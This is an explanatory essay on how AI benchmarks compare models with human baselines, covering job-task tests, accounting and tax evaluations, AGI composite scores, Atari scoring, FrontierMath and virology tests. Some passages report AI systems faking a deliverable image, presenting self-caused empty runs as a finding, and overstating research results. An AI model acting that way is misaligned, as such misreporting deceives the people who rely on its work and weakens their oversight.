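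File formats matter less than one might expect. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate on GDPval was 14% for plain text, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint. Different occupations use different formats, so this doesn't show that spreadsheets are easier than prose. When the Remote Labor Index launched, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, too few to explain a failure rate above 97%.

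The two studies also judged the work differently. Evaluators of the freelance projects knew that the professional's version was the reference, whereas GDPval's graders saw no labels. The freelance project evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, while GDPval's graders spent more than an hour. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time. The team then rechecked the AI deliverables that had passed, which can only lower the automation rate.

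A more lenient judge would still leave most of the gap. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did but still far below 84.9%. One reason the AI judge passed more is that GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, which only someone who opened the 3D model would notice. A cleaner test of how much task size matters would split the same freelance projects into separate assignments and have the same people judge both the parts and the whole.

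### The parts of a job that neither test includes

Even an AI with a perfect score on both tests would be untested on much of the work in most jobs. OpenAI counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, so GDPval can include nurses even though much of their job is physical. An AI can match nurses at writing a care plan without being able to put in a drip. GDPval's 220 public tasks correspond to 208 of the 1,470 tasks, or 14%, that the US Department of Labor lists for the occupations it covers.

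GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and projects that require client contact. In both, the AI gets its instructions once and hands in its work once. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help.

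Patwardhan and colleagues tested a small part of this by cutting the prompts to 42% of their usual length, removing hints such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A new employee might do worse too, but employees can ask questions and usually learn how their workplace does things.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on work done by Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs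 produced nothing. It then presented these empty runs as an important finding about the models.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a follow-up in which none of six models, including those two, met the employee standard. This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task from the October test after finding that Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing it, however much of the job it has taken over.

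Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly on these benchmarks to change jobs without replacing them. People would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. That seems a fair reading of the evidence so far, though AI may take over the checking too.

### Accountants and tax advisers

Comparing tests within one profession removes much of the difference in type of work. In October 2026, two companies published accounting and tax results that look contradictory.

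*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes Mercor's test of 12 licensed accountants, who averaged five and a half years' experience, although Barton calls them junior. They worked through four versions of the month-end close, the routine for settling a company's books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and fill in a table. The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual results from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts.

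Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tested models on 50 tax engagements. The median engagement came with 30 files, such as tax returns, contracts and photographed receipts, and the model had to produce a return, a review or advice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%. Opus 5.5, a newer model than the one that beat the accountants, had a pass rate of 9.2%.

The work does differ, because Mercor's tasks had a defined answer, while Surge AI's agents had to notice problems that the client hadn't raised. In one case, a woman called Anna asked whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. GPT-6 Astra correctly told her that either date would qualify for a large tax break, but in five attempts it never warned her that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027. Opus mentioned the deadline all five times, so an AI can show this kind of judgement in at least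 some cases.

The scoring also differs, and may matter just as much. Surge AI passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so an agent that gets most of the work right can still fail most tasks. For example, if a task has 40 criteria and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it will miss no more than two, and so pass, only about 22% of the time. The best score among Mercor's accountants was about 90%, so none would have passed at 95% either, even on the simplified tasks.

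Surge AI gave no score for human tax advisers, so its result can't show that people do better than AI. A strict threshold makes sense because a missed deadline can cost a client a lot. But that threshold is for deciding whether to trust the work unchecked, and many professionals might also fail it without a colleague to review their work.

Mercor's human score needs careful interpretation for a different reason. The company had simplified the tasks from APEX-Accounting, a benchmark it designed to make models fail. Barton explains that many experts may spend tens of hours building such tasks, so one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. A low AI score on the original benchmark would therefore be little evidence that an accountant could do better. Even the simplified tasks had traps that compounded, so missing one number could ruin a score. The task writers had expected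 junior accountants to average only 30%. One of them said "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

The accountants also worked without the colleagues or knowledge of the company that a real employee would have. The study is good evidence that AI is better at searching files and following detailed accounting instructions. It has much less bearing on whether a company could do without its accountants, and Barton doesn't claim that it could.

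Both firms sell data for training AI, and a benchmark that current models fail helps advertise that data. This is a good reason to look closely at how each firm chose its tasks and thresholds. The perfect score Mercor gave an AI is harder to explain this way, though a finding that AI beats accountants also attracts attention.

### AI research

AI companies have tried hardest to automate their own research, and here too the results depend on the size and type of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports on research tasks that staff gave to the company's agents. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

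As with easy and hard cases, any overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. That mix can change, since staff decide what to delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate their progress.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports a test of a much larger piece of research. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method and still didn't solve the task completely.

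An agent can be good at running experiments and still fail here, because it also has to choose a promising idea and recognise when it isn't working. Misreading the results is especially harmful because each experiment builds on the last. But the models were compared with a human method that had already succeeded, and researchers' many failed ideas weren't counted. The test therefore shows that these models fell well short of a successful human invention, but not how they compare with an ordinary researcher who has the same budget and a few weeks.

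Dividing the field into smaller tasks helps locate what is missing. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. Counting the automated tasks still wouldn't show how fast research would go. If AI instantly did the tasks that fill 90% of researchers' time, they could work at most ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before.

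### Forecasts for tasks and for jobs

AI researchers' forecasts also reflect the difference between tasks and jobs. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of them to predict when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047.

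Others had to predict when the full automation of labour would be possible, meaning that for any occupation, in the question's wording, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. The forecast probability reached 50% in 2116.

Taken literally, the two answers are inconsistent. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that beat people at every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later. An occupation is even called a "task" in the second question. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because respondents were told in both questions to consider only what was feasible. They were also told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury.

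The order of the questions may have contributed. People who received the version about occupations began by giving dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and naming a job they expected to be among the last automated. This would have made them think of hard cases, whereas "every task" in the other version may have made people think of ordinary ones. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody had to notice the conflict.

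The size of the gap depends on the probability at which the forecasts are compared. The forecast chance of machines beating people at every task reaches 10% in 2027, and the chance of full automation reaches 10% in 2037, only ten years later. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the 50% date is sensitive to how many people expect a very long wait. As an extreme example, suppose 55% of respondents are certain that full automation will be feasible by 2060, and the rest are certain that it is centuries away. The average passes 50% by 2060. If the first group shrinks to 45%, the 50% date becomes centuries later.

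A later date for occupations could make sense if respondents thought of a task as something an employer can specify and check, as in GDPval. A job also includes deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for the result over months or years. Machines could therefore outperform people at every listed task before they could replace a person in the job. Anna's tax deadline is a small example of the work that would remain.

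Machines could also be better and cheaper than a person at each task bought separately, but cost more for the whole job. A household might be able to get a different machine for each task of a care worker, such as lifting, cooking, cleaning and conversation, with each machine better than the worker and cheaper per hour of use. But the household would need each machine for only part of the day, so the full set could cost more than one person who does everything.

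Both readings support some delay, but 69 years is hard to justify. Within three years of the survey, AI had begun to produce finished freelance projects and to catch tax problems that clients hadn't mentioned, so it is also improving at the skills a job requires beyond its separate tasks. The forecasts are also unstable. In the 2022 survey the two dates were 2060 and 2164, and a year later the second was 48 years earlier. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. A respondent who counts "work out what the client needs" as a task has little reason to give different dates.

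## What does a composite score hide?

A job calls for several skills at once, and claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) cover even more, since the term usually means AI that matches people across most or all mental abilities. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

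Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* distinguishes a system's level of intelligence from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A composite score combines level and generality into one number, so a system with a score of 50 may have earned half marks in every domain, or full marks in half the domains and none in the rest.

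### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and formed ten domains from the rest.

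Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. The table shows the results as a percentage of the points available.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 50 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
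| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| AGI score | 27 | 58 |

Some versions of the work give GPT-5 a total of 57. The totals differ because GPT-5 gets five points for working memory in the summary table but four in the detailed results.

Tasks within the domains also carry different weights. In hearing, speech recognition is worth four points and keeping a musical rhythm is worth one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, so two graders could give the same system different totals. They equate 100% with mastery of everything on the list, more than they would expect of a typical graduate.

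These scores are now more than a year out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model* still used the old figures in November. Newer models would surely do better on some parts, such as working out an unstated rule from feedback, where GPT-5 got no points. AGI Society reports that Astra has since scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a system has to figure out without instructions, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests.

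That jump raises the question of whether an updated table should give credit for aids such as long inputs and web search. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that hide a weak memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, instead recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. An AI that keeps good notes might get zero for memory storage under the first approach but could do well under the second.

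### How far can a strength make up for a weakness?

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which is the same as taking the ordinary average of the ten domains. GPT-5's perfect mathematics therefore offsets its missing memory. The extent to which a rule allows this is its *compensability*. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, adjusts it with a family of averages called generalised means. For $n$ domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an exponent $p$, the composite is

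$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. With $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of $1/s_i$. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but as $p$ approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

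Lowering the exponent of a generalized mean lowers the composite score of an uneven profile. Scores of 90 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 50 (exponent 1), a geometric mean of 30 (exponent 0) and a harmonic mean of 18 (exponent −1). Two scores of 50 give 50 whatever the exponent.

The next table gives Fourati's results for the two real models. The last column applies the same rules to an invented system that is perfect in nine domains and has no long-term memory storage.

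| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Perfect except for one zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16 | 50 | 81 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0 | 16 | 25 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all exponents from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 | 38 |

None of these rules can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 does at least as well in every domain. When each model has its own strengths, the rule can decide which one wins. Fourati also lists the results of four models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5), but Claude has the higher geometric mean (42.3 to 39.7). The order reverses because of one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 would lead on both averages.

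### The case for each rule

The arithmetic mean is easy to explain, and ten more points in any one domain always add one point to the total. It suits abilities that people use separately. Hendrycks and colleagues weight every domain equally to reward breadth, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also raise the main objection themselves, that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Elsewhere they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which sounds more like an argument for a stricter rule than the mean.

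The geometric mean fits work that needs every ability in turn. If a job had one step from each domain, and each domain score were the independent chance of completing that step, the chance of finishing the job would be the product of the scores, as in the earlier twenty-step job. The geometric mean would then be the single chance that, applied to every step, gives the same chance of finishing. But domain scores are shares of points, not chances of success, and few jobs draw on all ten domains; copy-editing, for example, doesn't need a sense of rhythm.

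The harmonic mean is the right way to average speeds over equal distances. A car that covers half its route at 30 kilometres an hour and the other half at 60 averages 40, because it spends longer on the slow half. The tenfold limit on speeding up AI research mentioned earlier comes from the same arithmetic, which also implies that a job never finishes if one of its stages never does. That is too harsh a model for most weaknesses, since a person or a tool can often step in where the AI fails.

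Fourati argues for the stricter rules from human psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and an extreme weakness often goes with real difficulty in daily life. But when someone's scores are similar, every rule gives nearly the same answer, so tests of people seldom show which rule is right. The choice of rule matters much more for AI because its scores are so uneven, and the human evidence is of little help in choosing a rule for such uneven scores.

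As a compromise, Fourati prefers the average over exponents from −1 to 1. It distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-5, which the harmonic mean doesn't, and it still penalizes a severe weakness. But the range is also a choice. For GPT-5, averaging from 0 to 1 gives about 46 and averaging from −1 to 0 gives about 1, so the published 24 is halfway between them.

Fourati also notes that a composite of 24 is closer than one of 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a different benchmark would support a different composite. In Fourati's own list, GPT-5.1 scores 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 but 94% on a mathematics contest.

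Hendrycks and colleagues cap each domain at full marks, so a system can reach 100% only by getting full marks in all ten, whichever average is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also reads their definition as requiring human-level ability across the whole profile. Fourati and Hendrycks and colleagues therefore disagree about how far GPT-5 was from that level, but none of them thinks it had reached it.

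Requiring a good result in every domain can also be stricter than it sounds. One milestone that Burnell and colleagues describe is a system that beats the median person in each of ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would manage that. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real share must be higher, but the typical person would still fail.

### Merging and splitting the domains

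Whether researchers count wins by domain or average the scores, the result depends on where they draw the boundaries between domains. The table applies different groupings to GPT-5's results.

| Grouping | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten original domains | 58 | 16 | 0 |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 62 | 55 | 47 |
| Mathematics split into three | 65 | 21 | 0 |
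| Memory storage split into three | 48 | 2 | 0 |

Merging the two kinds of memory replaces their scores of 0 and 40 with a single domain score of 20. This removes the zero, so the geometric mean more than triples, to about 55. Fourati imagines a better model, labelled "GPT-6?", whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 while its other scores stay the same. Its geometric mean would also be about 55, so merging two domains raises the score about as much as the imagined improvement in the AI.

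Merging the domains also changes the weights, since memory counts for two domains in ten before the merger and one in nine after it. If the merged domain keeps a weight of 20%, the arithmetic mean stays at 58, but the geometric mean still rises to 50. Reweighting can't cancel the effect of merging under the stricter rules, because the merged domain's score is already an ordinary average, in which the higher retrieval score has offset the lower storage score before the stricter rules are applied.

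The splits are just as easy to defend. Algebra, geometry and probability are different subjects, and Hendrycks and colleagues already divide memory storage into three parts: linking items, remembering the gist of a story and recalling something word for word. Treating those three parts of memory as separate domains lowers GPT-5's arithmetic mean by ten points, while splitting mathematics into three domains raises it by seven.

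Researchers disagree about these boundaries. Burnell and colleagues also have ten faculties, but they combine storage and retrieval into "memory" and measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Making only these two changes to Hendrycks and colleagues' list would raise GPT-5's arithmetic mean to 66. But Burnell and colleagues also include a faculty for learning from experience, where much of the weakness in storing new information would probably reappear.

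The CHC theory doesn't determine which abilities a composite score should include or how to weight them. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) takes only five domains from it and gives half the total weight to sensory and motor ability, so a system with neither could score no more than 50%. *A minimal dynamical model* reduces the ten domains to two groups, one for acquired knowledge and one for reasoning, and omits vision and hearing. The arithmetic means of GPT-5's scores within those groups are 66 and 50. The arithmetic mean of those two numbers is 58 and their geometric mean is 57, so the choice between the two kinds of mean barely matters any more. GPT-5 still scores zero for storing memories, but the average for acquired knowledge now hides that score.

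Fourati's appendix also applies the geometric mean within each domain. With the original weights, GPT-5's score falls from 70 to 19 in reasoning and from 60 to about 1 in hearing, because it scored zero on some of the smaller tests. Using the geometric mean both within and across domains would lower the composite to about 1. The same test results can therefore place GPT-5 anywhere from about 1% to 65% of the way to AGI, even with no rule stricter than the geometric mean.

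### What replaces a zero

A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, so GPT-5's 16 needs some explanation. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, or floor, which stands for the smallest ability that a test could detect. The result depends heavily on this number:

| Floor, as a percentage of full marks | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39 |
| 0.1% | 31 |
| 0.0001% | 16 |
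| 0.000001% | 10 |
| No floor | 0 |

Fourati sets the floor at $10^{-6}$. The main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, which would give a geometric mean of 10. The published 16 fits the 0-to-1 scale used in the appendix. Converting percentages to fractions changes the verdict here unless the floor is converted as well, and a verdict should not depend on the choice of scale.

Nobody measured GPT-5's memory storage precisely enough to choose between these floors. Hendrycks and colleagues award only whole points, so a zero might hide some slight ability. One point out of ten for storage would have raised the geometric mean from 16 to 50, and two more points would have added only about five. The geometric mean makes the weakness in storage easy to see, but it is a poor measure of progress because it is so sensitive to the difference between zero and slightly more than zero.

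Both Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues recommend publishing a list of the ten scores, which needs no floor or exponent. Someone choosing an AI for a particular job could set a minimum for each ability the job requires and ignore the rest. The list makes the zero visible, but it still depends on how its makers drew the domain boundaries and weighted the tests inside each domain.

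### Fifty-seven Atari games

Researchers had faced the same problem years earlier with video games. From 2013 they tested AI on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s, and a set of 57 games became standard. The programs learned by trial and error to score more points, a method called reinforcement learning.

Points in different games aren't comparable, so researchers converted them into a human-normalised score:

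$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is a human tester's score, so random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%.

Unlike the AGI score, this one has no maximum. Suppose random play earns 200 points in some game, the tester 1,200 and the program 21,200. The program's score is 2,100%. If it only matches random play in twenty other games, it still averages 100% over all 21. A game in which the tester barely beats random play can have an especially large effect, because the program's lead over random play is divided by the tester's small one.

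*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that the leading programs of 2019, MuZero and R2D2, beat the human tester in 51 and 52 of the 57 games, often with scores above 1,000%. In the remaining games, they often failed to learn anything. A program that averaged 1,000% in 52 games and scored zero in the other five would still have a mean of 912%. Medians are less sensitive to extreme results, but they can hide even more failures. A program could score zero in 28 of the 57 games and still have a median above 100%.

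An average couldn't show what caused the failures. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, so a program that learns from points has almost nothing to learn from. In *Skiing*, each missed gate adds five seconds, but the program learns its total only at the end of the run and has to work out which of its many earlier moves were mistakes.

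The program Never Give Up was better at exploring, because it rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. But it did well in a smaller and different set of games. In *Surround*, R2D2 got the best possible score while Never Give Up did about as well as random play. Badia and colleagues built Agent57 on Never Give Up. Agent57 learns a range of strategies, from highly exploratory ones to those that only pursue points, and adjusts how often it uses each as it learns a game. It also varies how far ahead it looks. It was the first such program to beat the tester in all 57 games.

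Badia and colleagues also used a capped score, which counts anything above the tester's result as 100%. Success in one game then can't make up for failure in another, and the average reaches 100% only if the program at least matches the tester in every game. Agent57 did, so no choice of weights or type of average could put the tester ahead.

Ranking two strong programs still requires a rule for combining their scores across games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later program, MEME. After a billion frames of each game, MEME scored about three and a half times as much in *Asteroids* as Agent57 did after 90 billion, but only a third as much in *Alien*.

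Agent57's wins over the tester on every game also left open whether the tester was a good standard. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde had already collected human world records for 58 Atari games in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). On a scale where the tester scores 100%, the median record was 4,400% and the mean was 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading program at the time, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

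Toromanoff and colleagues then changed the scale to make the world record 100%. Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. Part of the gap might have come from the half-hour limit on its games, because people set many of the records over several hours. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions and removed the limit, its median was still 2.8%, and it beat three records.

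Agent57 was much stronger than Rainbow, so those figures don't show how it compared with the record holders. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still argued that beating the tester in every game was far from superhuman, and supplied records for all 57 games. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) proposed counting the games in which a program matches or beats the human record. This count stops one enormous score from dominating the result, but a program that narrowly misses a record gets no more credit than one that never learned to play the game.

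## Which humans should be the standard?

The Atari program Rainbow was superhuman compared with an ordinary tester but not with the world-record holders. Most tests raise the same problem, and researchers usually choose among six kinds of human standard.

| Standard | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Average adult | Can the AI do what most people can do without special training? |
| Trained professional | Is its work as good as the work people normally pay for? |
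| Specialist in the exact subject | Is it worth asking when an ordinary professional is stuck? |
| Best individual | Has it gone beyond what any one person has achieved? |
| Team | Can it match people who share out the work and check one another? |
| Union of a group | Can it solve as much as all the group's members between them? |

The *union score* in the last row is the share of problems that at least one person or team in a group solves. The right standard depends on what the AI would replace. A shop that wants help with its books should compare the AI with the bookkeepers it could hire rather than with the best accountant in the world.

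### Eight teams and 23 problems

In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the web and write code, but not use generative AI.

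The teams competed against OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on the benchmark. It solved five problems, or 22%. The teams solved between 13% and 26%, with an average of 19%. Together they solved eight different problems, for a union score of about 35%. The model therefore beat the average team by less than one problem and scored well below the union.

A union score gives people several shots at each problem. If each of the eight teams had an independent 19% chance of solving every problem, the union score would be

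$$1 - (1 - 0.19)^8 \approx 81\%$$

without any team being better than before. The real union score was much lower because the teams tended to solve the same problems. The average team solved about 55% of the eight problems that any team solved. The model solved five of the eight, and none of the others.

Extra attempts help AI too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the benchmark's hardest problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. The two sets of six only partly overlapped, so the runs together solved eight problems, or 17%. A fair comparison would set the problems solved by any of the eight teams against those o4-mini could solve in eight attempts, but Epoch AI scored o4-mini on one attempt.

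The union score has other weaknesses as a standard. If eight teams hand in different answers, a client who can't tell which is right can't use the union's 35%. The score also rises as the group grows. A union of all mathematicians would score close to 100% on FrontierMath, because it would include the people who wrote the problems.

The average, by contrast, understates what people can do. The advanced problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had an expert in all four. Suppose a team can solve 40% of problems in a subject where it has an expert and 10% elsewhere. With experts in two of the four subjects, it would average 25%, while a team with equally good experts in all four would average 40%. Epoch AI therefore put the real human level between the competition's two figures, at around 20% to 30%.

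Epoch AI had also made the competition easier for people by choosing problems that needed less background knowledge or matched the participants' expertise. It wanted to compare reasoning, and it thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark, which covers more subjects than any one person knows.

### Reweighting by difficulty

The competition had a different mix of easier and harder problems from the full benchmark. Epoch AI sorts problems into tiers, from undergraduate level (Tier 1) to research level (Tier 3), and tried to correct for the difference by weighting each tier by its share of the full benchmark.

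| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of the competition | Share of the full benchmark | Points per problem after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 |

Before reweighting, every problem was worth 4.3 points out of 100. Reweighting raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, the union score from 35% to 52%, and o4-mini's score from 22% to about 37%. The last figure can't be right, because o4-mini scored 19% on the full benchmark.

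Much of the trouble comes from the three Tier 2 problems. o4-mini's five solved problems can add up to 37% only if one was from Tier 1, two were from Tier 2 and two were from Tier 3. The two from Tier 2 then account for 27 of its 37 percentage points, and missing one would have lowered its score to 23%. Epoch AI also suspects that the easier problems in the competition were easier than others in the same tiers, and reweighting can't correct for that.

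Either way, the average team scores lowest, o4-mini comes next, and the union of the teams scores highest. This order would change only if someone compared the teams' adjusted 30% with the model's actual 19%, which would wrongly put the average team well ahead. If reweighting inflated everyone's score by the same factor, the average team would have scored about 15% on the full benchmark and the union about 27%, with the model's 19% still between them.

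Such adjustments matter much less now. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 in June 2026, far above even the union's inflated 52%. The model also scored 88% on the even harder problems in Tier 4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that tier.

The newer scores come from a corrected benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that the June update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The competition used the old version, so if its 23 problems were typical, nine or ten had errors, and the teams might have scored higher on a clean set. Each team also had only about 20 person-hours for all 23 problems, although a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. AI has clearly passed what those teams could do in an afternoon, but we can't tell from the competition what specialists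 would achieve with a few days for each problem.

### When a generalist meets specialists

Missing experts matter because tests that mix fields favour a system with some knowledge of every field. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions from ten fields, and each field's human specialist would get 90% in that field and 30% in the other nine, for an average of 36%. An AI that got 70% in every field would beat each specialist by 34 points overall but lose by 20 points in the specialist's own field. Together, the ten specialists would score 90% if each answered only the questions in their own field.

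*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows something similar with real people. Eight chemists and GPT-5.4, the best model tested, answered the same 600 multiple-choice questions about which feature of a molecule or reaction best explains an observed effect. Chen and colleagues then looked more closely at one chemist, a specialist in organic and medicinal chemistry.

| Human standard | People | GPT-5.4 on the same questions |
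|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight chemists | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Best of the eight | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Most popular answer among the eight | 99.7% | 76.7% |
| One chemist, inside his field | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| The same chemist, outside his field | 42.3% | 84.6% |

The model beats two of these standards and loses to three. Voting works so well because the chemists usually made different mistakes. On 414 questions, two or three of them answered wrong, and on 78% of those questions they chose different wrong answers. Unlike a union score, a vote needs no answer key, so a real group could use it.

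The specialist's results are weaker evidence than they look. He marked each question as inside or outside his field while taking the test, so he may have been more likely to mark hard questions as outside it. That would raise his score inside the field and lower it outside. The model also scored 14 points lower on the questions he marked as inside his field, so the two sets weren't equally difficult for it. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4's overall score comes from its breadth and that it still trails people at this kind of explanation. That may be true, but they split the results for only one chemist, and newer models have come out since.

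### Virologists on home ground

The Virology Capabilities Test was better designed to detect any advantage experts have in their own specialty. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the test's 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, many with a photograph. The non-profit built the test because AI that helps with virology could speed up work on vaccines but also help someone misuse a virus. Virologists wrote the questions from their own work, and other experts reviewed them. SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

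For the human baseline, virologists declared their specialities and received questions chosen to fit them. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. When SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had received, it beat 94% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, had come out in February 2024, more than a year before these results.

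Specialists therefore don't always beat AI in their own field. Their score of 22.1% could still reflect mostly good advice, though, because of how the questions are marked. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. If someone judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently, the chance of getting all six right is $0.78^6$, or about 22%. For someone who is right 87% of the time, the chance is about 43%, close to o3's score. If each statement were scored separately, the AI's lead in this example would be nine points instead of 22.

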